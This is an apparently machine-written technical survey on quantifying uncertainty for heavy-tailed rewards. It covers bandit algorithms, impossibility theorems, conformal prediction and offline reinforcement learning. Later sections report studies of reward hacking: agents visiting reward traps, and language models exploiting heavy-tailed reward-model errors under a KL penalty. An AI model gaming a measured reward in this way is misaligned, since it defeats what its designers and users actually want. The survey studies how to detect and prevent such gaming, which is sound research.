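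*A Scale Free Algorithm for Stochastic Bandits with Bounded Kurtosis* (Lattimore, 2017) assumes a known upper limit on kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one. Multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change it, so the agent doesn't need to know how large the rewards are. Lattimore argues that without some such assumption, an agent couldn't know whether to stop exploring an unpromising action.

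For an arm that pays a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing, the kurtosis is

(1 − 3p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p)),

which is about 1/p when p is small. The jackpot arm's kurtosis is 998, whether its prize is 1,000 or a million. For arms like this, a limit on kurtosis is a limit on how rare the prize can be. An agent that assumes a kurtosis of at most 100 has ruled out prizes rarer than about 1 in 100.

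Lattimore's algorithm estimates both the mean and the variance by median of means, then enlarges the variance estimate to allow for error. The agent keeps exploring an arm, with its upper bound set to infinity, until the arm has had enough pulls for a reliable variance estimate. Regret grows logarithmically even though the algorithm isn't given the variance. However, with the correct kurtosis limit of 998 and δ = 0.05, the jackpot arm's upper bound stays infinite for about 600,000 pulls. Much of that total comes from generous constants in the proof, but the required number of pulls also grows in proportion to the kurtosis. The Pareto arm doesn't satisfy the assumption of bounded kurtosis, because a finite fourth moment requires a tail index above 4.

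## Why data alone cannot certify the uncertainty

Every guarantee for a heavy-tailed arm so far has depended on something the agent knew in advance, such as a bound on a moment, a limit on kurtosis or the size of the prize. When the guarantee concerns an arm's mean, the agent cannot learn such facts from its rewards or even check them, as the jackpot arm shows.

### What 100 zeros leave open

Suppose an agent has pulled an arm 100 times and seen only zeros. Any of these four arms could have produced that record.

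| Arm | Mean | Probability of 100 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Pays 1,000 one time in 1,000 (the jackpot arm) | 1 | 90.5% |
| Pays 1,000,000 one time in 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.5% |
| Pays 1,000,000 one time in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.99% |

After 100 pulls without a prize, the likelihood ratio of the jackpot arm to the worthless arm is 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905, so an agent that started with even odds between them should still give the jackpot arm a probability of 47.5%. Raising the prize from 1,000 to a million multiplies the jackpot arm's mean reward by 1,000 but doesn't change the probability of this record, because the record contains no prizes.

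The 100 zeros do limit how often the arm is likely to give a nonzero reward. If it did so on more than 2.95% of pulls, the chance of seeing 100 zeros would be below 5%, so the agent can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. To limit the mean as well, the agent needs to know the maximum reward. If no reward can exceed 1,000, the agent can be 95% confident that the mean is at most 29.5, and after 5,990 zeros this limit drops below the safe arm's 0.5. If the agent doesn't know a maximum, the zeros don't limit how high the mean could be.

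### Bahadur and Savage's theorem

By the same reasoning, any method that always gives a finite upper bound on an arm's mean reward will fail on some arms. Let U be the bound that a method gives after n zeros, and take an arm that gives a reward of (U + 1)/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is U + 1, so the bound is too low whenever the first n rewards are all 0, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 pulls and a p of one in a million, the bound fails in 99.99% of runs. Making p smaller brings the probability that the bound holds as close to zero as one likes.

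Bahadur and Savage proved a general version in 1956. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists their conditions on the class of possible distributions: every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members also belongs to the class. The theorem covers sampling procedures that use randomness and decide along the way when to stop, so collecting the data more cleverly does not help.

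Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) state in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* that, for arms with finite variance, any method whose intervals are always finite has a worst-case coverage of zero. Knowing that the variance is finite doesn't help, because every arm in the argument above has finite variance. The agent would need to know a bound on the variance. Hammouda and colleagues also show that no test can reliably tell whether an arm's mean is zero. In the worst case, any test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 1, and an agent could get a total of 1 by ignoring the data.

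A method with correct coverage has to give infinite upper bounds, even for ordinary arms. Suppose we add a prize to the safe arm, large enough to raise its mean above any chosen number but so rare that 100 pulls will almost never include it. The rewards will nearly always look exactly like those from the original safe arm. A method with 90% coverage on all such arms must therefore give the original safe arm an infinite upper bound in at least 90% of runs.

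This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which implies that the usual intervals work for any fixed arm with finite variance after enough pulls. But the number of pulls needed has no upper limit across such arms, and the agent can't tell from its rewards whether it has made enough.

A lower bound on an arm's mean is easier to prove when rewards cannot be negative, because unseen large rewards can only raise the mean. The agent can clip every reward at 1 and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the clipped rewards. After 1,000 pulls of the Pareto arm, whose clipped mean is 0.615, this typically gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.58. This shows that the Pareto arm is better than the safe arm, without any assumption about the tail. But to justify no longer exploring such an arm, the agent would need to prove that the arm is poor, which it can never do from rewards alone.

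### Effective sample size

Since no finite interval works for all arms with finite variance, Hammouda and colleagues ask which arms allow one, and how long it must be. Let ξ = (X − μ)/σ be the reward in standard deviations from its mean, and let δ be the allowed failure rate. They define α as the largest γ for which

E[ξ², counting only rewards with ξ² ≤ nγ/ln(1/δ)] ≥ γ.

The left side is the share of the variance that comes from rewards within a cut-off, and the cut-off rises with the number of pulls, n. So α, which lies between 0 and 1, is roughly the share that comes from rewards common enough to appear in n pulls. The effective sample size is nα.

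For the jackpot arm, zeros account for 0.1% of the variance and jackpots for the rest. At 90% confidence, the cut-off excludes jackpots until n reaches about 2,300, so α is 0.001 until then. A thousand pulls therefore have an effective sample size of 1, which is also the expected number of jackpots. For arms with infinite variance, Hammouda and colleagues replace the squares with a lower power. With a power of 1.25, the effective sample size of a thousand pulls is 0.5 for the jackpot arm and about 130 for the Pareto arm.

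If the agent knows a lower bound on α, and nα is at least some constant times ln(1/δ), the best possible interval has a length of the order of

σ × √(ln(1/δ) / (nα)).

This is the length an agent with a known variance could achieve, with nα in place of n. To build the interval, Hammouda and colleagues estimate the mean by median of means. They compute the average squared distance from that estimate in each block and take the median of these averages as the variance estimate. This estimate can be too small by a factor of about α, so they widen the interval by a factor of 1/√α.

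The agent has to be given the bound on α because it cannot learn α from its rewards. The proof compares two arms that share most of their distribution. For 200 pulls, 95% confidence and an α of about 0.1, the first arm gives a normally distributed reward with mean 0.387 and standard deviation 1 on 98.5% of pulls, and −25.5 on the other 1.5%, so its overall mean is 0. The second arm is the same except that its rare reward is 0, which makes its mean 0.381.

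On average, three of the 200 rewards are rare ones, and they determine whether the mean is 0 or 0.381. Hammouda and colleagues stress that such rewards belong to the distribution, even if they look like outliers. In 4.9% of runs, no rare reward appears and the two arms produce the same data. An interval shorter than 0.38 cannot contain both means, so in each of these runs it would be wrong for one of the arms. If rare rewards made up 1% of pulls instead of 1.5% (with the first arm's loss enlarged to keep its mean at 0), 13% of runs would have none. A method that always gave intervals shorter than 0.38 could not then keep its failure rate at 5% for both arms.

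The second arm is easy to estimate on its own, because nearly all its rewards are normal. But to get correct coverage on arms like the first, an agent must use the longer interval on the second as well. Statisticians have found a similar loss of precision in other problems. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unknown pattern of missing values can make the best interval shrink only as 1/√(ln n) instead of 1/√n.

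Hammouda and colleagues tested their interval on mixtures of this kind with a true α of 1, 0.25 or 0.1. They used a lower bound of 0.25 on α throughout and tuned the method's constants only for α = 1. They compared it with Student's t interval and an earlier method by Devroye and colleagues, which assumes that averages fall on each side of the true mean at least a third of the time. All three did well or nearly so at α = 1. As α fell, the other two missed the mean more often than they should have, while the new interval kept its coverage but became longer. It kept its coverage even at α = 0.1, where the lower bound was false. The theorem doesn't guarantee coverage in that case, so the result is probably due to generous constants.

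The same procedure would fail on the jackpot arm. At 90% confidence it uses 24 blocks, and each block needs 693 pulls to have a better than even chance of containing a jackpot. So until about 16,600 total pulls, the estimated mean and variance would usually both be 0, and the interval would be a single point. But under the definition, α is already 1 from about 2,300 pulls, so the proof needs a lower cut-off than the one Hammouda and colleagues print.

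### Bandits with an unknown moment bound

A bandit agent needs low regret, which it might achieve without a valid interval. But Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023) showed in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that not knowing the tail also increases regret.

They considered an agent that knows which moment is finite but not its bound u. An agent that knows u can keep its worst-case regret, divided by u^(1/(1+ε)), below the same limit for every u. They proved that no algorithm can do this without knowing u. For finite variance, they found pairs of problems, with bounds u and u′, such that any algorithm's scaled regret on at least one of the two is at least a constant times (u′/u)^(1/4) × √T. If u′ is 10,000 times u, the factor (u′/u)^(1/4) is 10. Not knowing ε also increases worst-case regret by at least a factor of order T^(1/16), which is about 2.4 for a million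 rounds.

To remove the penalty, Genalti and colleagues then assumed truncated non-positivity, which requires that for every threshold M, the best arm's rewards with absolute value above M contribute zero or less to its mean. At M = 0, this means the best arm's mean cannot be positive. The condition suits problems in which rewards are losses, but it rules out the jackpot arm and the Pareto arm.

AdaR-UCB chooses its truncation level from the data, which requires enough nonzero rewards. Until it has counted about 12 ln τ such rewards from an arm, it gives that arm an infinite index, which forces the agent to keep pulling it. Here τ is the number of pairs of pulls so far, and only one reward from each pair counts. Over a million rounds, the algorithm would need to count about 160 jackpots from the jackpot arm. That takes over 300,000 pulls, because about half of the jackpots don't count. The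 forced exploration would protect the agent from an early run of zeros, although the algorithm's guarantee doesn't apply. But the agent would never stop pulling an arm that always pays 0, because it can't distinguish that arm from one that hasn't yet paid its first jackpot.

Genalti and Metelli later worked out the exact trade-off. Let F(T) describe how fast regret grows on any fixed problem, and W(T) how fast it grows in the worst case, after scaling by u. For finite variance, an algorithm that doesn't know u must satisfy

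F(T) × W(T)² ≥ constant × T².

With a known bound, F can be logarithmic while W grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Without a known bound, keeping W at √T would make F linear, and keeping F logarithmic would make W almost linear. The best compromise is for both to grow as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the worst case, W, rises from 1,000 to 10,000 because the agent has to guard against large rewards that have not appeared.

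Genalti and Metelli reach this compromise with a simple algorithm, AdaR-ETC. It pulls the arms in turn for a scheduled number of rounds, estimates each mean by median of means, and then commits to the best arm. The schedule depends on the number of rounds and arms, not on the rewards. If the agent doesn't know ε either, the same schedule still gives sublinear regret for each fixed ε, but no algorithm can guarantee this uniformly as ε approaches 0.

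The jackpot arm shows how much the constants matter. With two arms and a million rounds, the forced-exploration schedule gives each arm about 6,600 pulls, which bring 6.6 jackpots on average. That is enough data for an agent using the ordinary average to rank the jackpot arm above the safe arm in about 90% of runs. But the algorithm splits the pulls into 338 blocks of 19 and takes the median of the block averages. Nearly all of these averages are 0, so the median is also 0 and the robust estimator discards the jackpots. The agent then commits to the safe arm and loses about 497,000. It would typically choose the jackpot arm only in runs of about 400 million rounds or more. The theorem allows this because its bound includes logarithmic factors and a factor of √u, which is 31.6 here.

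### When ordinary rewards reveal the tail

Genalti and Metelli left open the question of the weakest assumption that restores the rates available when the moments are known. Do and Nguyen propose an answer they call visibility, which compares the part of the mean that an agent hasn't seen with the spread of what it has seen.

Take any set of rewards that an arm pays with total probability p, and imagine that none has appeared yet, as is typical after about 1/p pulls. The other rewards average less than the true mean if the missing ones are large. Let b be the amount that the missing rewards add to the mean, measured from the mean:

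b = E[(X − μ), counting only the missing rewards].

Let v be (1 − p) times the variance of the rewards that can still appear. The average of about 1/p such rewards has a standard error of roughly √(pv). An arm is visible with constants a and q if

b ≤ a × √(pv)

for every such set with p between 0 and q. In words, the unseen part of the mean is at most a standard errors of what the agent has seen. A confidence width based on the observed spread, multiplied by a suitable constant, then covers the unseen part too. The condition applies only to the best arm, and only to missing rewards that would raise its mean.

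For the Pareto arm, leaving out the largest rewards is the worst choice. The top fraction p of rewards contributes p^(1/3) of the mean, so b = p^(1/3) − p. The variance of the remaining rewards grows as p^(−1/3), so √(pv) is also of order p^(1/3), and b/√(pv) approaches √3 as p shrinks.

| Missing rewards | Unseen part, b | Standard error, √(pv) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto arm, top 25% | 0.380 | 0.058 | 6.6 |
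| Pareto arm, top 1% | 0.205 | 0.077 | 2.7 |
| Pareto arm, top 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.047 | 2.1 |
| Jackpot arm, the jackpots | 0.999 | 0 | infinite |

The Pareto arm is therefore visible with a = 7 and q = 1/4. The agent can infer from this arm's moderately large rewards that larger ones may follow. The jackpot arm has no such rewards. Without jackpots, its rewards have no spread, so no value of a is large enough unless q is below 0.001. In that case the condition holds trivially, because no set of this arm's rewards is rare enough to count.

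Do and Nguyen's algorithm, VT-UCB, needs a, q and the number of rounds, but no moment bound. It first takes the median of some trial pulls of each arm and then makes further warm-up pulls. From these later rewards it discards the ℓ furthest from the median, where ℓ is about 24 ln T. It averages the rest and computes a width w from their spread and the largest remaining distance. The index is

trimmed average + 3(1 + a) × w.

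The first 3w covers sampling error, and the extra 3aw covers the part of the mean that the agent discarded. If the best arm is visible with the given constants, regret grows logarithmically even when the other arms have only a finite mean. For arms with a finite moment of order 1 + ε, regret depends on ε and the gap in the same way as when the moments are known, apart from constants.

The warm-up takes 2ℓ/q pulls per arm. With a million rounds, a = 7 and q = 1/4, that is 2,656 pulls, after which the agent discards the most extreme eighth of the rewards. The Pareto arm's trimmed average is then about 0.57 and its index about 25, far above the safe arm's 0.5, so the agent stays with the better arm. The jackpot arm has typically produced two or three jackpots by then, but the agent discards them all, so the arm's trimmed average, width and index are all exactly 0. The agent moves to the safe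 arm, never returns, and loses about 498,000.

An agent could avoid this by setting q just below 0.001, but the warm-up would then take 664,000 pulls per arm, or 1.3 million rounds for the two arms. Much of that length comes from loose constants in the proof. Do and Nguyen also prove a lower limit: to keep regret close to logarithmic whenever the best arm is visible with constant q, an agent must be willing to pull an arm with no variance about (1/q) × ln T times. For the jackpot arm that is about 13,800 pulls over a million rounds, so the agent must be willing to pull it far more than 1,000 times even when the rewards so far give no reason to continue.

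The jackpot arm and the safe arm illustrate the converse. Suppose that when an arm always pays 0, an agent pulls it only 10 ln T times on average, or 138 times in a million rounds, before settling on the safe arm. In at least half of such runs, it pulls the arm at most 276 times. If the arm is instead the jackpot arm, the agent behaves the same way until the first jackpot, and the chance of no jackpot in 276 pulls is 76%. So in at least 38% of runs, it stops pulling the better arm and loses about 500,000, which makes its expected regret at least 190,000. This holds for every algorithm with that budget, however it estimates its uncertainty. More generally, Do and Nguyen show that regret grows as a power of T on any arm that violates the condition for an agent's budget.

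The agent cannot learn a and q either. Do and Nguyen prove that no algorithm has logarithmic regret on all visible arms without knowing these constants. The agent can relax the constants over time, which multiplies the regret bound by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. But slower growth also delays the protection. If the agent lowers q as 1/(2 ln t), q falls below 0.001 only after about 10²¹⁷ rounds.

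Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed widths are too large to be very useful. With the settings above, the Pareto arm's width would take about two billion pulls to fall below 0.5. Do and Nguyen tested the algorithm on two arms with normal rewards, a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.3 apart. Over 20,000 rounds its average regret was 2,866, hardly better than the 3,000 from pulling both arms equally. Less cautious settings, which have no guarantee, reduced the regret to 2,252, while UCB with the correct variance had a regret of 53. The experiments did not include heavy-tailed rewards.

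### Are real arms this difficult?

These results concern the worst case. The proofs fix the method and then choose an arm on which it fails, but the arms an agent meets in practice aren't chosen that way. Somebody who runs an advertising auction may reasonably object that no banner has a one-in-a-million chance of earning a billion dollars. A method that fails on some distributions may still work on the ones that agents meet.

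The reply holds for many problems. When the same process produces both ordinary and extreme rewards, as with the Pareto arm, the ordinary rewards provide information about the extreme ones. Visibility holds with fixed constants for every symmetric distribution with a finite mean, and for all Pareto distributions whose tail index is bounded away from 1. A cap on rewards can help even more. If no reward can exceed 10, an agent needs only 59 zeros to be 95% confident that an arm's mean is below 0.5, compared with 5,990 when the cap is 1,000.

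That argument is less convincing when rare rewards have a different cause from ordinary ones. Hammouda and colleagues cite insurance portfolios with very rare catastrophic claims, financial returns with occasional large losses or gains, and positioning errors when a GPS receiver loses its satellites. An insurer may learn little about the cost of a catastrophe from years of ordinary claims. Such cases don't require an adversary, and they are the ones in which a wrong estimate of the mean does the most harm.

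The reply also implies that the confidence comes from somewhere other than the arm's own rewards. Suppose an agent knows from experience with similar arms that one in ten is a jackpot arm and the others always pay 0. After 100 zeros, the probability that it has a jackpot arm has fallen only from 10% to 9.1%. It takes about 2,400 zeros to bring it down to 1%. The agent can justify a low estimate of the arm's mean from the start, but the justification rests almost entirely on the one-in-ten figure, which took thousands of pulls of other arms to learn.

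## What to check before relying on a reported uncertainty

Agents, and the people who run them, use reported uncertainty to make decisions. How much harm an underestimate does depends on the decision.

Suppose an agent stops exploring an arm once the sample standard error falls below 0.1. On the jackpot arm, a run of zeros will usually make it stop as early as the rule allows, with an estimate of 0.

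The rare outcome could also be a loss. For example, a system might handle cases alone when its uncertainty is low and otherwise pass them to a person. One case in 1,000 loses 1,000 units of reward if the system handles it alone. Passing a case to a person prevents that loss but reduces reward by 0.5. Working alone therefore loses 1 per case on average, twice as much as asking. But after 100 cases without a loss, the estimated loss from working alone is 0, with a sample standard error of 0, so the system stops asking. Because it keeps handling cases, it will eventually correct its estimate, but only after losing 1,000.

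In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records. Upadhyay (2026) points out in *UNIQ* that the agent cannot correct its errors by collecting new experience, so many methods are pessimistic and subtract an uncertainty penalty from each estimated value. Suppose the records cover 1,000 actions, 100 times each, and every action pays 1,000 once in 10,000 tries on average and nothing otherwise, for a true mean of 0.1. About ten actions will have paid out in the records, and their recorded rewards will average 10. If all members of an ensemble train on the same data, they agree on these inflated values, so a penalty based on their disagreement is zero and the agent picks one of those actions.

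Subtracting one sample standard error from the average works much better here. If an action has paid out a single jackpot, its standard error equals its average, so its penalised value is exactly 0. An action with two jackpots in 100 tries would still have a penalised value of 5.9, and there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the 1,000 actions has such a record.

An agent that discounts rewards its models disagree about faces the same risk, because it applies no discount when the models agree on a wrong estimate.

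### Checks on the rewards already seen

Some checks need only the agent's record. The table applies four of them to 99 zeros followed by a jackpot, and to 100 zeros.

| Check | 99 zeros and a jackpot | 100 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Average with and without the largest reward | 10 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Largest reward's share of the total | 100% | undefined |
| Number of jackpots | 1 | 0 |
| Observed variance, if the agent assumed 1 | 10,000 | 0 |

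All four give a clear warning after the jackpot. After 100 zeros, only the count does, and only if somebody already expects jackpots.

Recomputing the average without the largest reward shows how much the estimate depends on that one reward. The recomputed average isn't a better estimate, because it leaves out a real reward.

The largest reward's share also sets a minimum for the sample standard error. If rewards cannot be negative, n rewards always satisfy

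standard error / average ≥ √(share² − 1/n).

If one reward makes up 30% of the total of 100 rewards, the standard error is at least 28% of the average. A much smaller reported uncertainty needs some other justification, such as a reliable prior. By this test, the Gaussian posterior after the jackpot, 10 ± 0.1, is far too narrow. An estimate can still be unreliable when no single reward makes up a large share of the total. If the jackpot arm also paid 0.5 on every pull, 100 pulls without a jackpot would look the same as 100 pulls of the safe arm, and each reward would make up 1% of the total.

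Counting jackpots gives a rough idea of the estimated mean's relative accuracy. If the prize is known to be 1,000, one jackpot in 100 pulls gives a 95% interval for the mean of about 0.25 to 54, while ten in 10,000 pulls give 0.48 to 1.84. The count can't reveal larger prizes that haven't appeared yet. Suppose an arm also pays a million with probability one in a million, which raises its mean from 1 to 2. After 10,000 pulls, there is a 99% chance that the larger prize hasn't appeared, and the interval from ten ordinary jackpots excludes the true mean.

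Comparing the assumed noise variance with the variance of the observed rewards shows that the Gaussian posterior is unreliable as soon as the jackpot arrives. Before then, the observed rewards vary so little that the assumed variance of 1 wrongly appears too large.

Simulated tasks can test coverage directly, because their builder knows every arm's true mean. The test should run the whole agent, including its choice of arms, and report coverage separately for runs with and without jackpots. With about 900 runs, an estimate of 90% coverage has a standard error of one percentage point. But the result applies only to arms like the simulated ones. A simulator fitted to 100 rewards of zero would generate only zeros, so the test should also include prizes so rare that most runs never see one.

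### Estimating the tail

Adjusting the uncertainty to match the tail requires estimating how heavy the tail is, and that estimate can easily be wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) scored language models' outputs for toxicity and estimated ξ, which is 1 divided by the tail index when the tail is heavy. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot estimates had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, although each used only the 100 highest scores.

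Even the larger estimates were misleading. The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, so they could not have a heavy tail, yet the estimates of ξ for the four models tested were between 0.9 and 1.2. When Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails.

To detect a difference Δξ between two sources with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, Zhou derives a minimum number of extreme values from each:

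n ≥ 15.7 × (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)².

A tail index estimated from a short record is a poor basis for setting an agent's uncertainty. Telling an index of 1.5 from one of 1.3 would take about 4,400 extreme rewards per arm, or 88,000 pulls if the top 5% count as extreme. If two Pareto arms have the same smallest reward, the one with index 1.3 has a mean 44% higher than the one with index 1.5. Tail shapes can differ in practice. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports clearly different tails of error severity in 85 of 210 pairs of open-weight language models.

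### Predicting the next reward is not enough

Checking an agent's forecasts against new rewards can provide almost no evidence about whether it has estimated the mean well. On the jackpot arm, the forecast "the next reward is 0" is right 99.9% of the time, but the arm's entire value comes from the 0.1% of pulls where the forecast is wrong.

Scoring forecasts by squared error helps only slightly. Always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 1,000, compared with 999 for always predicting the true mean. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 16,000 new rewards.

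Conformal prediction, a popular way to calibrate forecasts, has the same limitation. Suppose an agent sets aside 99 rewards when fitting its model, then measures its absolute prediction error on each. For 90% coverage, it takes the 90th smallest error and extends its next forecast by that amount on both sides. If the 99 rewards and the next one are exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to have arrived in any order, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The interval therefore contains the next reward with probability at least 90%.

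This argument uses only ranks, so it works for any tail, even if the mean is infinite. But the guarantee is about the next reward. On the jackpot arm, an agent that predicts 0 gets an interval containing only the point 0, which covers 99.9% of future rewards but not the mean. On the Pareto arm, a one-sided 90% interval ends at about 1.55, and would still end there after a million pulls. Its width reflects aleatoric uncertainty, so it doesn't measure how well the agent knows the mean.

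Asking for higher coverage doesn't solve the problem. A 99.9% interval is infinite unless the agent has set aside at least 999 rewards. With exactly 999, the interval extends as far as the largest error. In 37% of runs, those 999 rewards include no jackpot, and the interval is again the single point 0. The coverage guarantee still holds because it averages over all runs. It also averages over situations, so coverage can be poor in a particular one. The guarantee can fail if the agent changes its behaviour and starts to meet different situations.

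### Conformal calibration in offline reinforcement learning

Upadhyay uses a conformal quantile for a more modest purpose, to put ensemble disagreement on a common scale. A disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another. UNIQ therefore measures how far the ensemble's value estimates miss on held-out steps, each time comparing the estimate for one state with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next. It then computes

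u = disagreement / (1 − δ quantile of those errors),

where δ is the share of errors allowed to exceed the quantile. The agent is more cautious in states where u is high. Upadhyay is clear that the quantile only rescales the disagreement and guarantees nothing about any single state, and that the conformal coverage holds only at the moment of calibration, because the value networks keep changing.

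The tests covered nine datasets of simulated robots that walk, run or hop. UNIQ averaged 85.2 on the benchmark's normalised scale, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it extends, and 92.9 for EDAC. EDAC trains a much larger ensemble and needs an estimated ten times as much memory. UNIQ's scores are averages over three seeds, and the scores for IQL and EDAC come from published reports.

On one hopping dataset, removing the division by the quantile cut the score from 59.3 to 16.1, so this scaling can matter a lot. But that comparison used a single seed, and UNIQ scored 101.6 on the same dataset in the main results. The strength of the pessimism also needed tuning for each task. One setting scored 77.4 on a walking dataset but only 13.7 on the hopping one.

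These robots earn reward continually as they move, so the results don't show how UNIQ would perform when rewards are rare and large. If all the ensemble members predict the same wrong value, the uncertainty u is zero at any quantile.

### Discounting rewards when models disagree

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high measured reward without doing what its designers wanted. The method, UARD, scores each action as

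μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where μ is the average value estimate of an ensemble, σₘ is the ensemble's disagreement and σₕ is the disagreement among human raters. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the discount.

In the main comparison, agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, which offered a tempting reward but counted against the true goal. Over ten runs, a standard deep Q-learning agent averaged 4,289.5 trap visits in the last 100 episodes, while UARD averaged 274, or 93.6% fewer. Three methods that limit policy changes or penalise unfamiliar actions did no better than the standard agent. (Another table, apparently for the same grid and period, gives 141 visits for a simpler baseline and 10 for UARD, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

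An ablation separated the effects of the two signals.

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 16.2 |
| Both signals measured, but no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount based on rater disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount based on ensemble disagreement only | 4 |
| Discount based on both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty helped little until the agent acted on it. Singha attributes the benefit of the second signal to cases where the ensemble reaches "spurious agreement" on a misleading reward. But the human raters were simulated, and one of them gave erratic scores specifically at the traps, so the experiment supplied a warning where the agent needed it. Real raters may all like the same bad answer, which would remove that warning. Singha also tested noisier ratings, but only with Gaussian noise, not heavy-tailed errors.

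Another weakness of the formula is that a jackpot can make the agent's choice depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose each ensemble member sees half the data and the record contains one jackpot, so σₘ is about equal to μ. Without the rater term, the score is μ / (1 + λαμ), which can never exceed 1/(λα). With λ = 5 and α = 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes 0.38, below the safe arm's 0.5. If the same rewards were recorded in thousands, the estimate of 0.01 would become 0.0098, far above the safe arm's 0.0005.

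In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) train an agent on many possible reward functions instead of using a penalty. Under each function, they score a group of the agent's actions by the best action in the group. If each of m equally likely reward functions favours a different action, the best policy picks each of those actions with probability 1/m. The agent therefore hedges only across the reward functions included in training.

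### Heavy-tailed errors in reward models

Developers often train a language model against a learned reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors, they usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its answers and those of the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed.

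Suppose the original model gives answers with reward above t with probability q. A new model raises that probability to c/t, which increases the average reward by about c or more. For small probabilities, the divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln((c/t) / q).

If the reward has a Pareto tail with index 1.5 and minimum 1, the probability q of a reward above t is t^(−1.5). For a gain of c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.0001 nats, and it approaches zero as t grows. For an exponential tail, q is e^(−t), and the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats. With a heavy tail, a model can therefore gain any amount of measured reward with almost no divergence by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model greatly overrates, even if its answers become no more useful.

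Kwa and colleagues also proved that the best policy can become arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens if errors and true quality are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, with one ambiguous case on random text. They also searched for extreme inputs and found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence for a reward gain of only 0.02. They cautioned that light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that errors are light-tailed, and that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

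Later measurements agree with the earlier ones. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) sampled 5,000 continuations from each of two unfinished solutions to a math problem and found that the upper tails of the scores looked like a truncated normal distribution. Samples of that size would probably miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To see what heavy tails would do, the researchers raised the size of each reward to a power of up to 10 and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the results. Under the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.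 Penalties based on Rényi divergence mostly prevented the collapse, because they penalize large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily than KL does. The researchers also observed heavier tails when they trained a model to exploit a reward model.

Their guarantee covers heavy tails whose moments are all finite, so it does not cover a tail like the Pareto arm's. In the calculation above, the Rényi divergence of order a still approaches zero unless a(α − 1) is at least α, where α is the tail index. For an index of 1.5, the order must be at least 3. Choosing a safe penalty therefore requires some knowledge of the tail. A bounded reward would also prevent the problem, as Kwa and colleagues note, but clipping removes real high rewards along with errors.

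### Uncertainty for language model agents

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that a single number, or one for each kind of uncertainty, is not enough for an agent that talks with people. One reason they give is that definitions of these kinds of uncertainty conflict. Suppose a model has concluded that a coin lands either always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if defined as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to minimal if defined as the number of hypotheses that remain.

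Conversation blurs the categories further. If a user asks when a film came out without naming the country, the uncertainty is irreducible given the question alone, but the agent can remove it by asking which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues want agents to recognise missing information, ask about it, and explain in words which possibilities remain and why. This is good advice for heavy-tailed rewards, because "The average is 10, but all of it comes from one payment in 100 pulls" is far more useful to a person than "10 ± 0.1".

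They accept that numbers are still better when another program uses the result, for example to withhold answers whose uncertainty is above a threshold, and that the two traditional categories help in choosing training data. It then matters how accurate the numbers are.

### Rankings and magnitudes

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on tasks with known posteriors. To make training data, they took the inputs of 13 real datasets, drew a function from a known prior, and added noise to its values at those inputs. Because they knew the prior and the noise, they could compute the correct posterior, exactly or by simulation. They varied the function type, noise pattern and data coverage, which gave 312 tasks, each with ten seeds.

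Their main measure of true epistemic uncertainty is

posterior variance + (posterior mean − method's prediction)².

This penalises a method for being confidently wrong. After the jackpot, the beta agent's posterior for the jackpot arm has a mean of 1.82 and a variance of 1.65. If that posterior is correct, a method that predicts 10 has a true epistemic uncertainty of 68.6, even if it reports almost none.

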